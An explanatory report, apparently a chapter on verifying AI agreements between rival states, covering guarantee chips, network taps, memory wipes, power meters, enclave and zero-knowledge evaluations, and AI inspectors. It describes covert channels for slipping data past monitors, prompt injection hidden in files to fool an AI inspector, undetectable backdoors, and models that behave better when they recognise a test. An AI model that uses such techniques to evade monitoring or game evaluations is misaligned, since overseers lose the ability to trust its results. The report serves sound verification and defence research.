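If the guarantee processor's design were open, both states could read it and question anything they couldn't explain. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from existing open designs such as OpenTitan. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, the states' engineers have a realistic chance of reviewing all of it, and mathematical proofs could rule out some kinds of error. This is a good way to address the fear of a flaw in the design, but the states still couldn't tell from the design whether the factory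 had followed it.

**Random destructive inspection.** Inspectors could pick finished chips at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare them with the design. If the factory had altered every chip, one successful inspection would be enough. If it had altered only some, the sampling formula applies. Suppose State A needs 2,000 altered processors among 200,000 to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors who destroy 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they can recognise an altered chip. They would miss a change that leaves the visible structure intact, however many chips they destroyed.

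The same inspection gives State A much less protection against spying, because one altered chip in the right server might be enough to steal a model. If inspectors destroyed 3,000 of the 200,000 chips, they would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of picking the altered one. The inspectors must also choose the chips after delivery and guard the rest until installation, or the supplier could later swap good chips for altered ones.

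**Supervised factories.** Petrie and colleagues propose making key components in separate facilities that all parties can monitor. Observers could then watch for changes and swaps that a later inspection might miss. Monitoring works only for new chips, and the factory's owner would have to let rivals see valuable production methods. Petrie and colleagues admit that a first system built from existing chips would "not be entirely trustworthy", because nobody supervised how those chips were made. They would use it temporarily, alongside inspections, whistleblowers and espionage.

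**Several makers.** Each state could supply its own guarantee processor, and a claim would count only if both processors signed it. State A could then fake a claim only by corrupting State B's chip as well as its own. This is the strongest of the four replies for checking whether a claim is true, because State B no longer has to trust State A's factories. But secrecy becomes harder. The Ritual engineer makes the same point about companies that run copies of a program, where one honest copy is enough to expose a false result but every extra copy is another place where a secret can leak. State A would have to let its rival's chip read its models' data and be sure that the chip couldn't send out anything except the agreed verdict.

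Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but *AViD Workshop 2026* expresses doubt that governments should rely mainly on it or on any other trusted hardware inside a rival's data centre. It says that measurements from outside the chips would probably be harder for a well-funded state to manipulate. Nuclear inspectors have long struggled to trust each other's electronics and have looked for ways to do without shared chips.

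## Monitoring a data centre without a chip that both sides trust

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of untrusted instruments long before AI data centres existed. Suppose a treaty limits warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation measurement could confirm this but would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The host fears that the inspector's instrument will record those secrets, and the inspector fears that the host's instrument will pass any object.

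### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

One answer is an *information barrier*, a closed system that analyses the secret measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Of the two examples Cankaya describes, CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation, the analysis of a compressed radiation spectrum. Both sides still have to trust the electronics inside. By Cankaya's account, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. No accepted method can prove that an electronic device has no hidden weakness. In one experiment he cites, researchers sabotaged a chip just by changing the impurities that control how its silicon conducts, a change that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to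 reveal.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a warhead test in *Nature* that keeps the secret out of electronics altogether. Neutrons pass through the object and reach a grid of detectors filled with tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, it can leave a visible bubble. Before the test, the host secretly puts some bubbles in each detector, choosing the numbers so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. With a total of 1,000, three of the detectors might look like this:

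| Detector | Bubbles added in secret | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 850 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If the warhead is genuine, every total is 1,000, apart from random variation, and reveals nothing about the design.

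The host could try to choose bubbles that make the fake pass. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead, such as one taken from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use with which object. If the host has tailored one set to the fake and the other to the real warhead, the inspector has an even chance of pairing them the wrong way round and exposing the host. Five repetitions reduce the host's chance of escaping detection to 1 in 32. The host has to fix the secret bubbles before the random choice, so they work like a commitment.

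The test needs a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, and a mismatch can reveal something about the object. Glaser and his co-authors tested the method in computer simulations, and in 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it in a laboratory with arrangements of metal cubes.

State B can't identify an AI model by sending neutrons through a chip, so it can't copy this test directly. But Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. The preparations include secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system that states could extend quickly once they had the political will.

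### Following one request through the data centre

Cankaya's design from June 2026 assumes that State A and State B will never trust the same chip. Each state therefore uses its own chips and checks everything the other's chips send out. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. He assumes that each government colludes with all the companies on its territory, State A to cheat and State B to steal secrets.

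Suppose a customer asks State A's chatbot to translate a letter.

1. The letter travels along a cable to a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the translation returns along the same cable. A network tap on the cable receives both, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' requests.
2. The tap hashes this traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. Nobody can reprogram its circuits, and they don't interpret the content, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.
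3. Both states receive the hashes, store them and record when they arrived. The tap doesn't send its own timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
4. State A hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the tap sent only the correct hashes. It keeps the readable data, known as the plaintext, and lists which hashes cover which question, answer or file.
5. Later, State B picks a random sample of hashes, including the ones that cover the translation. State A delivers the plaintext and the details needed for a replay to a sealed room inside the data centre.
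6. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. State A trusts one, State B trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each cluster reassembles the letter and the translation, checks them against the hashes, runs the model again and tests whether the work was permitted.
7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, both states receive the same short result. When nothing is wrong, it lists only the hashes checked, and when something is wrong, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

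The clusters need fast AI chips to repeat the work, and neither state can be certain that its own chips are free of sabotage. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster in two. A small, simple device holds State A's claimed result, while the fast chips receive only the inputs. A sabotaged chip has no claimed result to copy, so it has to do the calculation to produce a match.

Checking whether a model is on the approved list is a simple comparison, but checking whether State A used it for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud, requires judgement. Cankaya would leave that judgement to "inspector agents", AI systems that read the plaintext inside the room. Readers of his draft objected that such agents would raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among those alarms. He lists the agents' reliability as an open question.

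### Checking the other side's device

State B's tap reads all of State A's traffic, so State A must be sure that only hashes come out. It uses *optical splitters*, which divide the light from one fibre between two. The simplest type is two fibres with their glass cores fused together. It contains no chip, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

```
State B's tap ──► splitter 1 ──► State A's repeater ──► splitter 2 ──► State B
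                      │                                     │
                      ▼                                     ▼
             State A checks                        State B's tap checks
             the hashes                            for alterations
```

At splitter 1, State A gets a copy of the tap's output and compares it with its own hashes. Correct hashes could still carry a secret in their timing or in slight changes to the light. State A's repeater removes any such secret by converting the signal to electricity and back to light, then sending it at times the tap can't control. But State A could alter the hashes in the repeater, so splitter 2 returns a copy to State B's tap.

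State B must send its choice of hashes into the sealed room without opening a route for plaintext to leave. Cankaya proposes a one-way link, with a laser but no light detector at the sending end and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. An optical isolator between the two ends blocks light travelling backwards. State A also watches the link through splitters, and any backward signal would reveal an attempt to leak data.

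### The Oxford tap design

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, describes the tap in more detail. Cankaya is also its lead author, so neither design is independent support for the other. The Oxford device sits where traffic enters and leaves the whole data centre, while the June design can put a tap on each group of chips. The Oxford paper also leaves the replay to other systems.

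Its device includes an *active warden*, which removes hidden messages from the technical information attached to each packet. For example, the sender can choose a port number for each connection. A sender that used port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 could smuggle out about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The warden replaces such numbers with random ones. If one state supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so both states commit to numbers, then reveal and combine them. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message.

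The tap's hashes need further protection because, unlike the commitments described earlier, they include no secret random number. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time. If the tap hashed each token separately, State B could identify it by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens and finding the match. The paper estimates that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It recommends sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

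State A also has to store the plaintext. For a site with 100,000 chips, the paper estimates up to 1.26 million terabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. State A should need much less storage in practice, because the estimate assumes that it stores about 200 bytes for every token and compresses nothing.

### Memory challenges and wiping

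A tap records what passes through a cable, but State A could keep a secret model in the servers' memory without sending it anywhere. State B can check for this with a *memory challenge*, a timed question about data that should be in a particular memory. State B's device loads random data onto a server and later requests the value at a random position. The server can read the value from its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds. Fetching it from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and even a very fast solid-state disk takes about 3 microseconds. A late answer therefore suggests the data is somewhere else.

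Cankaya estimates that on a well-tuned connection, the delay from using another server is about ten times the normal variation in timing. But he knew of no demonstration of a network device telling one server's main memory from another's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test for the memory of a single GPU. The verifier fills part of that memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a new random number, and the GPU has to compute a hash that reads the data in a scattered order. The paper reports that the delay from using memory outside the GPU is visible even over a network.

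State A could still copy the right data into place just before a challenge. To prevent this, State B can fill all of the server's memory with random data that State A can't compress. This erases the previous contents, so the method also serves as a *verified wipe*. If State A secretly kept 1 per cent of the memory, 300 random questions would expose it with about 95 per cent probability. A wipe would destroy a hidden training run unless State A had a copy elsewhere, and any copy leaving the monitored area would have to pass a tap. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to build verification on such challenges, partly because they might not require changes to the data centre's hardware.

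The main drawback of wiping memory is lost working time. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports first experiments with Nvidia H200 chips, estimates that a full wipe of a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. It estimates that wiping one GB200 compute tray without its disks would take 43 minutes. Doing this monthly would take up 0.1 per cent of the tray's working time, compared with 3.3 per cent for a 24-hour wipe. But if State B skips the disks, State A can keep a secret model on them.

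### How much work a power meter can miss

Analogue sensors, such as power meters, microphones and antennas, measure the physical effects of computing from outside the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that their coarse readings can be an advantage between rivals because they reveal little of commercial value. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a meter to look for the rhythm of training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work of any kind a meter could miss.

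This is difficult because the same number of operations can use very different amounts of energy. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Kimpson and colleagues measured these differences on Nvidia A100 chips, which can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose State A declares that its 16-bit work uses 42 per cent of this capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second.

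- At the highest energy cost they measured, 2.19 picojoules per operation, the declared work would draw 287 watts.
- At the lowest cost, 1.10 picojoules, it would draw 144 watts. State A can run the cheap version and secretly use the other 143 watts.
- The power the chip draws apart from the declared work varies by another 41 watts, so State A has 184 watts to hide.
- Hidden 8-bit operations can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could pay for about 361 trillion of them per second.

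The hidden work could therefore reach 116 per cent of the chip's capacity for 16-bit work. It would also fit in the available time, because the chip is free for 58 per cent of the time and can run 8-bit operations twice as fast. In general, if *C* is the number of declared operations and *E* is the uncertainty about the remaining energy use, the meter can't rule out

((*r*_high − *r*_low) × *C* + *E*) / *r*_hidden

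hidden operations, where each *r* is an energy cost per operation. The free time sets a second limit, and whichever limit is lower applies.

This is a worst case, and no real schedule may reach it. When the researchers tried to build such a disguise, they hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity without using more energy than an honest run. State B can reduce the worst case if it knows more, and each row of this table keeps the assumptions above it:

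| What State B knows or assumes | Largest amount of hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 116% |
| A rerun shows how much energy the declared work needed | 34% |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as the realistic AI work tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was not starting from cold | 5.9% |

The worst case falls to 34 per cent only if State B knows the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably check. Otherwise it stays near 100 per cent. If the hidden work is training, it probably needs 16-bit numbers too, which would reduce the near-100 figure to 66 per cent.

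The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter. A meter outside the server would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would make it easier for State A to hide work. Kimpson and colleagues also don't show how to extend the result from one chip to a whole site. If the lowest figure did apply to a whole site, State A could still hide the work of nearly 12,000 chips in a data centre with 200,000. Power readings can therefore support other evidence, but they can't replace an account of what the chips did.

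### Pilots and missing parts

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, according to its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The recomputation uses DiFR, the statistical test for comparing a model's answers with a rerun. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which plays the attacker, has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The post relies on the companies' own descriptions of these projects and gives no test results. Lucid's arrangement should produce stronger evidence than a demonstration designed by the company, because Lucid can't choose which attacks to face.

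Many of the parts already exist, but for easier settings than a data centre run by a rival state:

| Part | Built or measured | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Commercial taps that record traffic on stock exchanges | A tap whose hashes both states check |
| Active warden | A version built from a reprogrammed network switch | A version with fixed circuits and jointly chosen random numbers |
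| Sealed room | Replay software, tested on single models | Clusters from several parties that must agree before any result leaves |
| Memory checks | First wiping experiments and a timing test for a GPU | Wiping and checking a whole cluster |
| Power meter | Energy measurements on individual A100 chips | A limit on hidden work for a whole site |

The Oxford team has only simulated its device in software, at about 39 megabits per second. One typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Specialised hardware already performs similar tasks at such speeds. The team expects that a few engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months.

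### Weak points and replies

The taps are useless if State A can lay another cable that bypasses them. Cankaya proposes using guards, cameras and sensors to monitor the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, who enters and which devices those people touch. Inspectors would check the splitters and one-way links at random. State A could practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the system. Cankaya replies that State A would have to defeat every layer at once and forge plausible hashes, because State B would notice if the hashes stopped arriving. This reply relies on the equipment having been installed correctly, and the draft doesn't specify how to ensure that.

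**Physical leakage.** State A could also send data past the taps by radio, sound, heat or signals on the power lines. Cankaya considers it impractical to block every such channel, so he aims to keep leaks below a kilobit per second with filters, enclosures and jamming. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the site, but a paragraph of text would take a few seconds. State A could still question a hidden model and receive short answers. The Oxford design doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre either, so preventing this depends on separate checks of what the chips are doing.

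The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because State B's computers there read State A's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than the whole data centre. But if every data centre has its own room, State A has more places to protect.

**Traffic that nobody can reproduce.** As described earlier, State A can hide messages in any differences that a replay tolerates. The Oxford paper estimates that even with statistical checks, State A could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. At 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the site is fully busy and State A controls every answer. The main remedy is the exact replay that Cankaya demonstrated for inference. *Verifying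 AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a more gradual measure, based on how well a permitted computation predicts each token. Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message. A prototype is planned.

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would break exact replay, and that any update could introduce one. After Cankaya's reply, the reader withdrew the objection for inference but not for training.

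**Training traffic.** During training, chips exchange far more data with each other than a chatbot exchanges with its users. The taps could surround the whole cluster, which avoids recording this internal traffic, or they could randomly sample the internal cables. Amodo is testing whether splitters work at the speeds these cables use. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects that some links would need new optical parts, though the industry is already moving to the type of fibre his taps require. If a training run spans several data centres, he would sample the links between them in the same way. He would start by monitoring inference, and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

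**Deliberate faults.** State B's cluster in the sealed room could send a message by failing on purpose. If it returned a wrong verdict whenever a letter contained a certain name, the clusters would disagree, nothing would leave the room, and State B would learn one bit from the missing result. Cankaya suggests that the states agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if the clusters exceed it. Even ten faults a month would allow 120 bits a year, almost enough for a common type of encryption key, so State A should keep long-lived keys out of the room.

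State A can fake faults too, by cutting off an answer and blaming the hardware. The Oxford paper estimates that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If State A faked that many and chose where to cut off answers of up to 8,000 tokens, it could send about 1,000 bits a day. The paper suggests looking for unusual failure rates, or having the warden add random failures to obscure the message.

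## Proving how a model behaves

Even a full account of State A's hardware and traffic would not show State B how the approved models behave. Suppose State B approved them because it believed they would not help anyone build a biological weapon. State A could back up that belief with three kinds of claim:

- **Identity:** this answer came from that model.
- **Score:** this model answered 62 per cent of that test correctly.
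- **Guarantee:** this model will never explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Claims about a model's identity and scores concern past computations, so proofs, reruns and attestation can all support them. A guarantee about its behavior also covers every prompt that anyone might send in future. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has more than 5,300 digits. No existing mechanism can support such a guarantee for a large language model.

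Testing supports a weaker claim about how often the model fails. By the sampling formula, 3,000 harmless answers in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on less than 0.1 per cent of such questions. At 17 billion requests a day, that allows up to 17 million failures daily. To show that the site would produce fewer than one failure a day, State B would need about 51 billion harmless answers. The test questions would also have to resemble the ones users ask, but someone who wants a weapon will keep rephrasing the question until one version works.

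### Tying a test to the system in use

A good score means little if State A tests one system and serves another. As well as the surrounding software, a hash of the weights leaves out the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. State A could take the test with a system prompt that forbids any discussion of pathogens, then delete that sentence the next day. It should therefore commit to everything that shapes an answer:

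```
system hash = H(weights, system prompt, filters, settings, software)
```

The test certificate and the record of each later answer would both contain this hash. If State A computes it as the root of a Merkle tree, it can show an inspector the system prompt without revealing the rest. But every update changes the hash, so the two states have to agree on which updates require a new test. The hash also can't cover material the model retrieves while running, such as web pages.

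*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a hash of a model's weights to link a test of the model to its later use. The provider answers users immediately, and a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the answer came from weights with the hash on the test certificate. Random challenges would extend this protection to answers that no user doubts, as sampling does for State A's log.

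*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, to link a model's test results to the answers it gives users. Before serving anyone, the enclave fetches the test certificate from a public log and compares the hash in it with the hash of the model it has loaded. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise, each user receives a signed statement that connects the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

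The enclave can also handle compressed models, whose hashes differ from the original's. It takes in the full model, compresses it and signs a statement linking the two hashes. State B then knows where the compressed model came from, but not whether it behaves the same way. Schnabl and colleagues found that a compressed Llama model correctly answered 51.4 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the two set-ups could process.

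State A might also submit a weaker model than the one it trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification methods recommends requiring proof that the tested weights are the ones from training or deployment. If State A has trained a model but not yet released it, the proof would have to come from the training records.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic's plan to "sign" outputs as the work of particular weights is one of two ambitious security projects it chose in April 2026. In May it moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on other security work. On 19 October it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

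While building it, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless error. The company also renamed "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it now thinks that several methods can protect the integrity of its outputs and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

The result is encouraging because it comes from a working commercial service, but Anthropic is reporting on its own system and gives no error rates or description of the method. Signatures on internal traffic can expose an intruder who alters tokens in transit. They would prove much less if Anthropic itself were suspected of cheating, because the company could sign a false output. State B would need a way to check the system that creates the signatures.

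### A test in which both sides keep their secrets

Testers often have secrets too. Independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, so they have to send their questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. As explained earlier, State B can't safely send State A its questions about biological weapons.

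The design by Schnabl and colleagues protects both sides. Applied to the two states, it works as follows:

1. An enclave starts with software that both states have examined. It creates a pair of keys and attests to its software and its public key.
2. Both states check the attestation.
3. State A encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them. State B does the same with its questions and the program that marks the answers.
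4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything. It then runs the test in a *sandbox*, a compartment that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The marking program produces a single overall score.
6. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program, and publishes it in a public log.

State A hasn't read the marking program, which could leak part of the weights disguised as a score. But a percentage with one decimal place carries only about ten bits, so this would take far too many tests to be worthwhile. A more practical problem is that State A can't inspect the questions after a bad score and argue that the test was unfair. Schnabl and colleagues have a regulator approve the questions and the marking program beforehand. Two rival states would need a third party that both trusted to read them.

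The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts for each of three tests. These enclaves have no GPU, so the model produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by about 22. Newer chips protect the GPU as well, so they should avoid the 22-fold increase.

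In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of this kind on one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), adds that the model ran on Nvidia H100 chips in Google's cloud. One set of unpublished prompts came from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI tests, and another from Singapore's AI safety institute, which was looking for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

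The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software through which each side submitted its material and approved the other's code. It had tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, in a pilot that *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues, describes as small-scale. The pilot used the public model GPT-2 and public biology questions, so it had no real secrets to protect, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The 2026 tests were therefore an advance. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on Google not to attack its own machines, just as State B would have to rely on State A.

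### The same test with zero-knowledge proofs

South and colleagues' method does not need trusted hardware. The developer runs the model on each test question and proves that weights with a stated hash produced the answer. It can publish all the proofs together, or add a further proof that reveals only the overall score. Revealing only the score makes the test less informative. A face-recognition system can score well overall and still fail badly for some groups, which outsiders could discover only from the individual results.

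Their language model had 250,000 weights, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. At that speed, a test with 500 one-word answers would take about 16 days. FlashProve is fast enough for models more than a million times larger. By default it proves a single token, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. At 111 tokens a second, it could prove the answers to 500 questions of about 1,000 tokens each in roughly 75 minutes.

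State B still can't keep its questions secret, because State A has to run the model itself to create the proof. If State A commits to its weights before it sees the questions, it can't train that model on the questions, but State B can't safely reuse them. The private tests that South and colleagues discuss hide the questions from the public, not from the developer. The method therefore can't be used for questions that are dangerous in themselves.

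| Test | Model | What the tester learns | What the developer learns | What the result relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 weights | the score or all the answers, and the general architecture | all the questions | the mathematics and the proof software |
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion weights, compressed | one overall score | the score and a hash of the questions | Amazon's enclave |
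| Google DeepMind pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | the test results but not the weights | neither the prompts nor the responses | protected chips in Google's cloud |

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a second zero-knowledge system, ZkAudit, which also covers the training data. The trainer publishes hashes of its data and final weights, and proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a program that examines the data and weights, and the trainer proves what the program returned. State B could check, for example, whether the data contained a particular document. The system reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against harmful examples planted in the data.

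*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks when the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence they can recheck later. It favors enclaves when the parties trust the hardware, and sampling for a continuous stream of requests. State B's choice also depends on whether it can risk showing State A the questions.

### AI inspectors

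Some claims are too vague for a marking program to check. For example, State B might want to know whether State A's training code contains a step that teaches the model to recognise tests, and answering that requires reading and judgement. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives this job to an AI system inside an enclave. The system can list, read and search the prover's private files, but it can only answer the verifier with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

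Before the inspection, the prover hashes every file and gives the inspector the list, so it can't change a file once the questions begin. The inspector and the prover then add each request and reply to a chain of hashes, and both sign it. There are four possible answers to each question, so each answer reveals at most two bits, and a session limited to 40 questions reveals at most 80. That isn't enough to steal a 256-bit secret key, but four sessions could be, so State A would also need to limit the total number of questions across all sessions.

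Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The verifier was a second AI system, which broke each broad question into about five to ten simple ones. Each inspection took 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system always correctly reported that the code didn't implement the paper and hadn't produced its results. With the right papers, 37 of the 42 answers to these two questions were a plain "yes". Rowstron looked at the other five and thought they were probably right too.

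The system was less reliable on three questions about the code itself: whether it was complete, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers shouldn't depend on which paper the verifier has, but 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He also gave a coding tool full access to the files, and its answers differed from 11 of the 105 original answers, all 11 on these three questions. In one case, the inspector had labeled a codebase complete, but the tool found that its source files were empty.

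These results are hard to turn into an error rate because Rowstron did not check every answer by hand, and the inspector and the coding tool both used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so they may miss the same things. The experiment also simulated the enclave and sent the files to Google's model outside it. A smaller model could run inside the enclave and keep the files private, but would probably be a worse inspector.

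State A could also manipulate the inspector by hiding instructions in its files, such as a comment telling any AI reader to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron acknowledges that this might work, and relies on the signed record to deter it. A court could order the prover to disclose this record, which would contain the hidden instructions. Two states may have no such court, and only State A can decrypt the detailed record. State B can ask the inspector whether the files contain hidden instructions, but State A could have used those instructions to tell it to say no.

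The hashes also don't show that the files are the ones State A uses. To check this, the two states would have to compare the hashes with the system hash of the deployed model or with the records of the training run.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A correct score can still mislead State B if State A has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger activates. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical amount of testing.

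The first method of planting a backdoor uses digital signatures. State A adds a step to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Ordinary inputs fail this check, and the model answers normally. Someone who has State A's secret key can sign an input, and the model then gives whatever answer State A has planned. State B would have to forge a signature to find even one input that activates the backdoor.

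The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that internet security also relies on. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. If State B could examine the weights, it might find the step that checks signatures.

In the second method, the trainer hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to set up the model, and even a tester who has the weights and the training data can't detect it. But Goldwasser and her co-authors proved this only for some simple types of model, not for transformers, and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. State B therefore can't rule out a backdoor by asking a language model more questions, but examining the model's internals might still help.

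### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one experimental run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. A good result may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

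Keeping the questions secret stops State A from training on those exact questions, but a model can still recognize an artificial scenario as a test, even one it has never seen. State A could even train its model to spot test questions and behave well only then, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. The enclave would still produce a valid certificate with an accurate score, but the score wouldn't show how the model behaves outside tests.

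### Scores that depend on the tester

How a tester asks and marks the questions also affects the score. Schnabl and colleagues report 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed Llama model without worked examples in the prompt, while its developer reported 66.7 per cent with five. Leaving out answers that the marking program couldn't read raised the compressed model's score from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent.

Chance also affects scores. The compressed model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent in three set-ups that differed only in the machine used. With 500 questions and a score near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.4 points. If the agreement banned models that scored above 50 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge, a model like this could pass or fail by chance.

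State A has a reason to want a low score on such a test. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a low one may only mean that the tester didn't find the right way to ask. A more thorough search can find much more, as Anthropic showed when it built an automated system to attack its own filters, which block questions about biological weapons. It compared the system with people who had competed for prizes to break the filters. The automated attack was better than the best human one in 23 of 24 comparisons and equal in the other. It took one or two days, while the competitions had lasted weeks or months.

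MIRI judges that testers are still falling behind the models. It thinks the abilities of the most advanced models are hard to measure, even with a secure test and proof of the model's identity. The two governments may also disagree about which scores indicate a dangerous model.

### What deeper access could add

Training records would help State B look for deliberate deception. An inspector could search the data for examples that reward good behaviour only in tests, and a checker could replay parts of the training to confirm that State A used the data it listed. ZkAudit's proof would expose a backdoor that State A added by editing the weights after training. The two states could generate the random numbers for training together, as they do when they choose which records to check, so that State A could not hide a backdoor in them. A backdoor planted through the data would go undetected unless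 the inspector recognised the suspicious examples.

These checks require complete records, which State A must commit to during training because it could forge them afterwards. They also require a place where the inspector can read some of State A's most valuable secrets, and a replay method that works for large training runs, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

Testers could also examine a model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. If they found a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, they could suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design for such access by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The design would let auditors record and alter activations inside an enclave and would limit what they can take out. The limits are necessary because activations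 can reveal a lot about the weights.

Anthropic says that all its recent safety reports include evidence from inside its models, so at least one developer already uses this approach on its own models. But State B would need a method that still works when State A has deliberately trained the model to defeat it. Failing to find a suspicious pattern wouldn't prove that the model has no hidden behaviour, because State B might not know what to look for.

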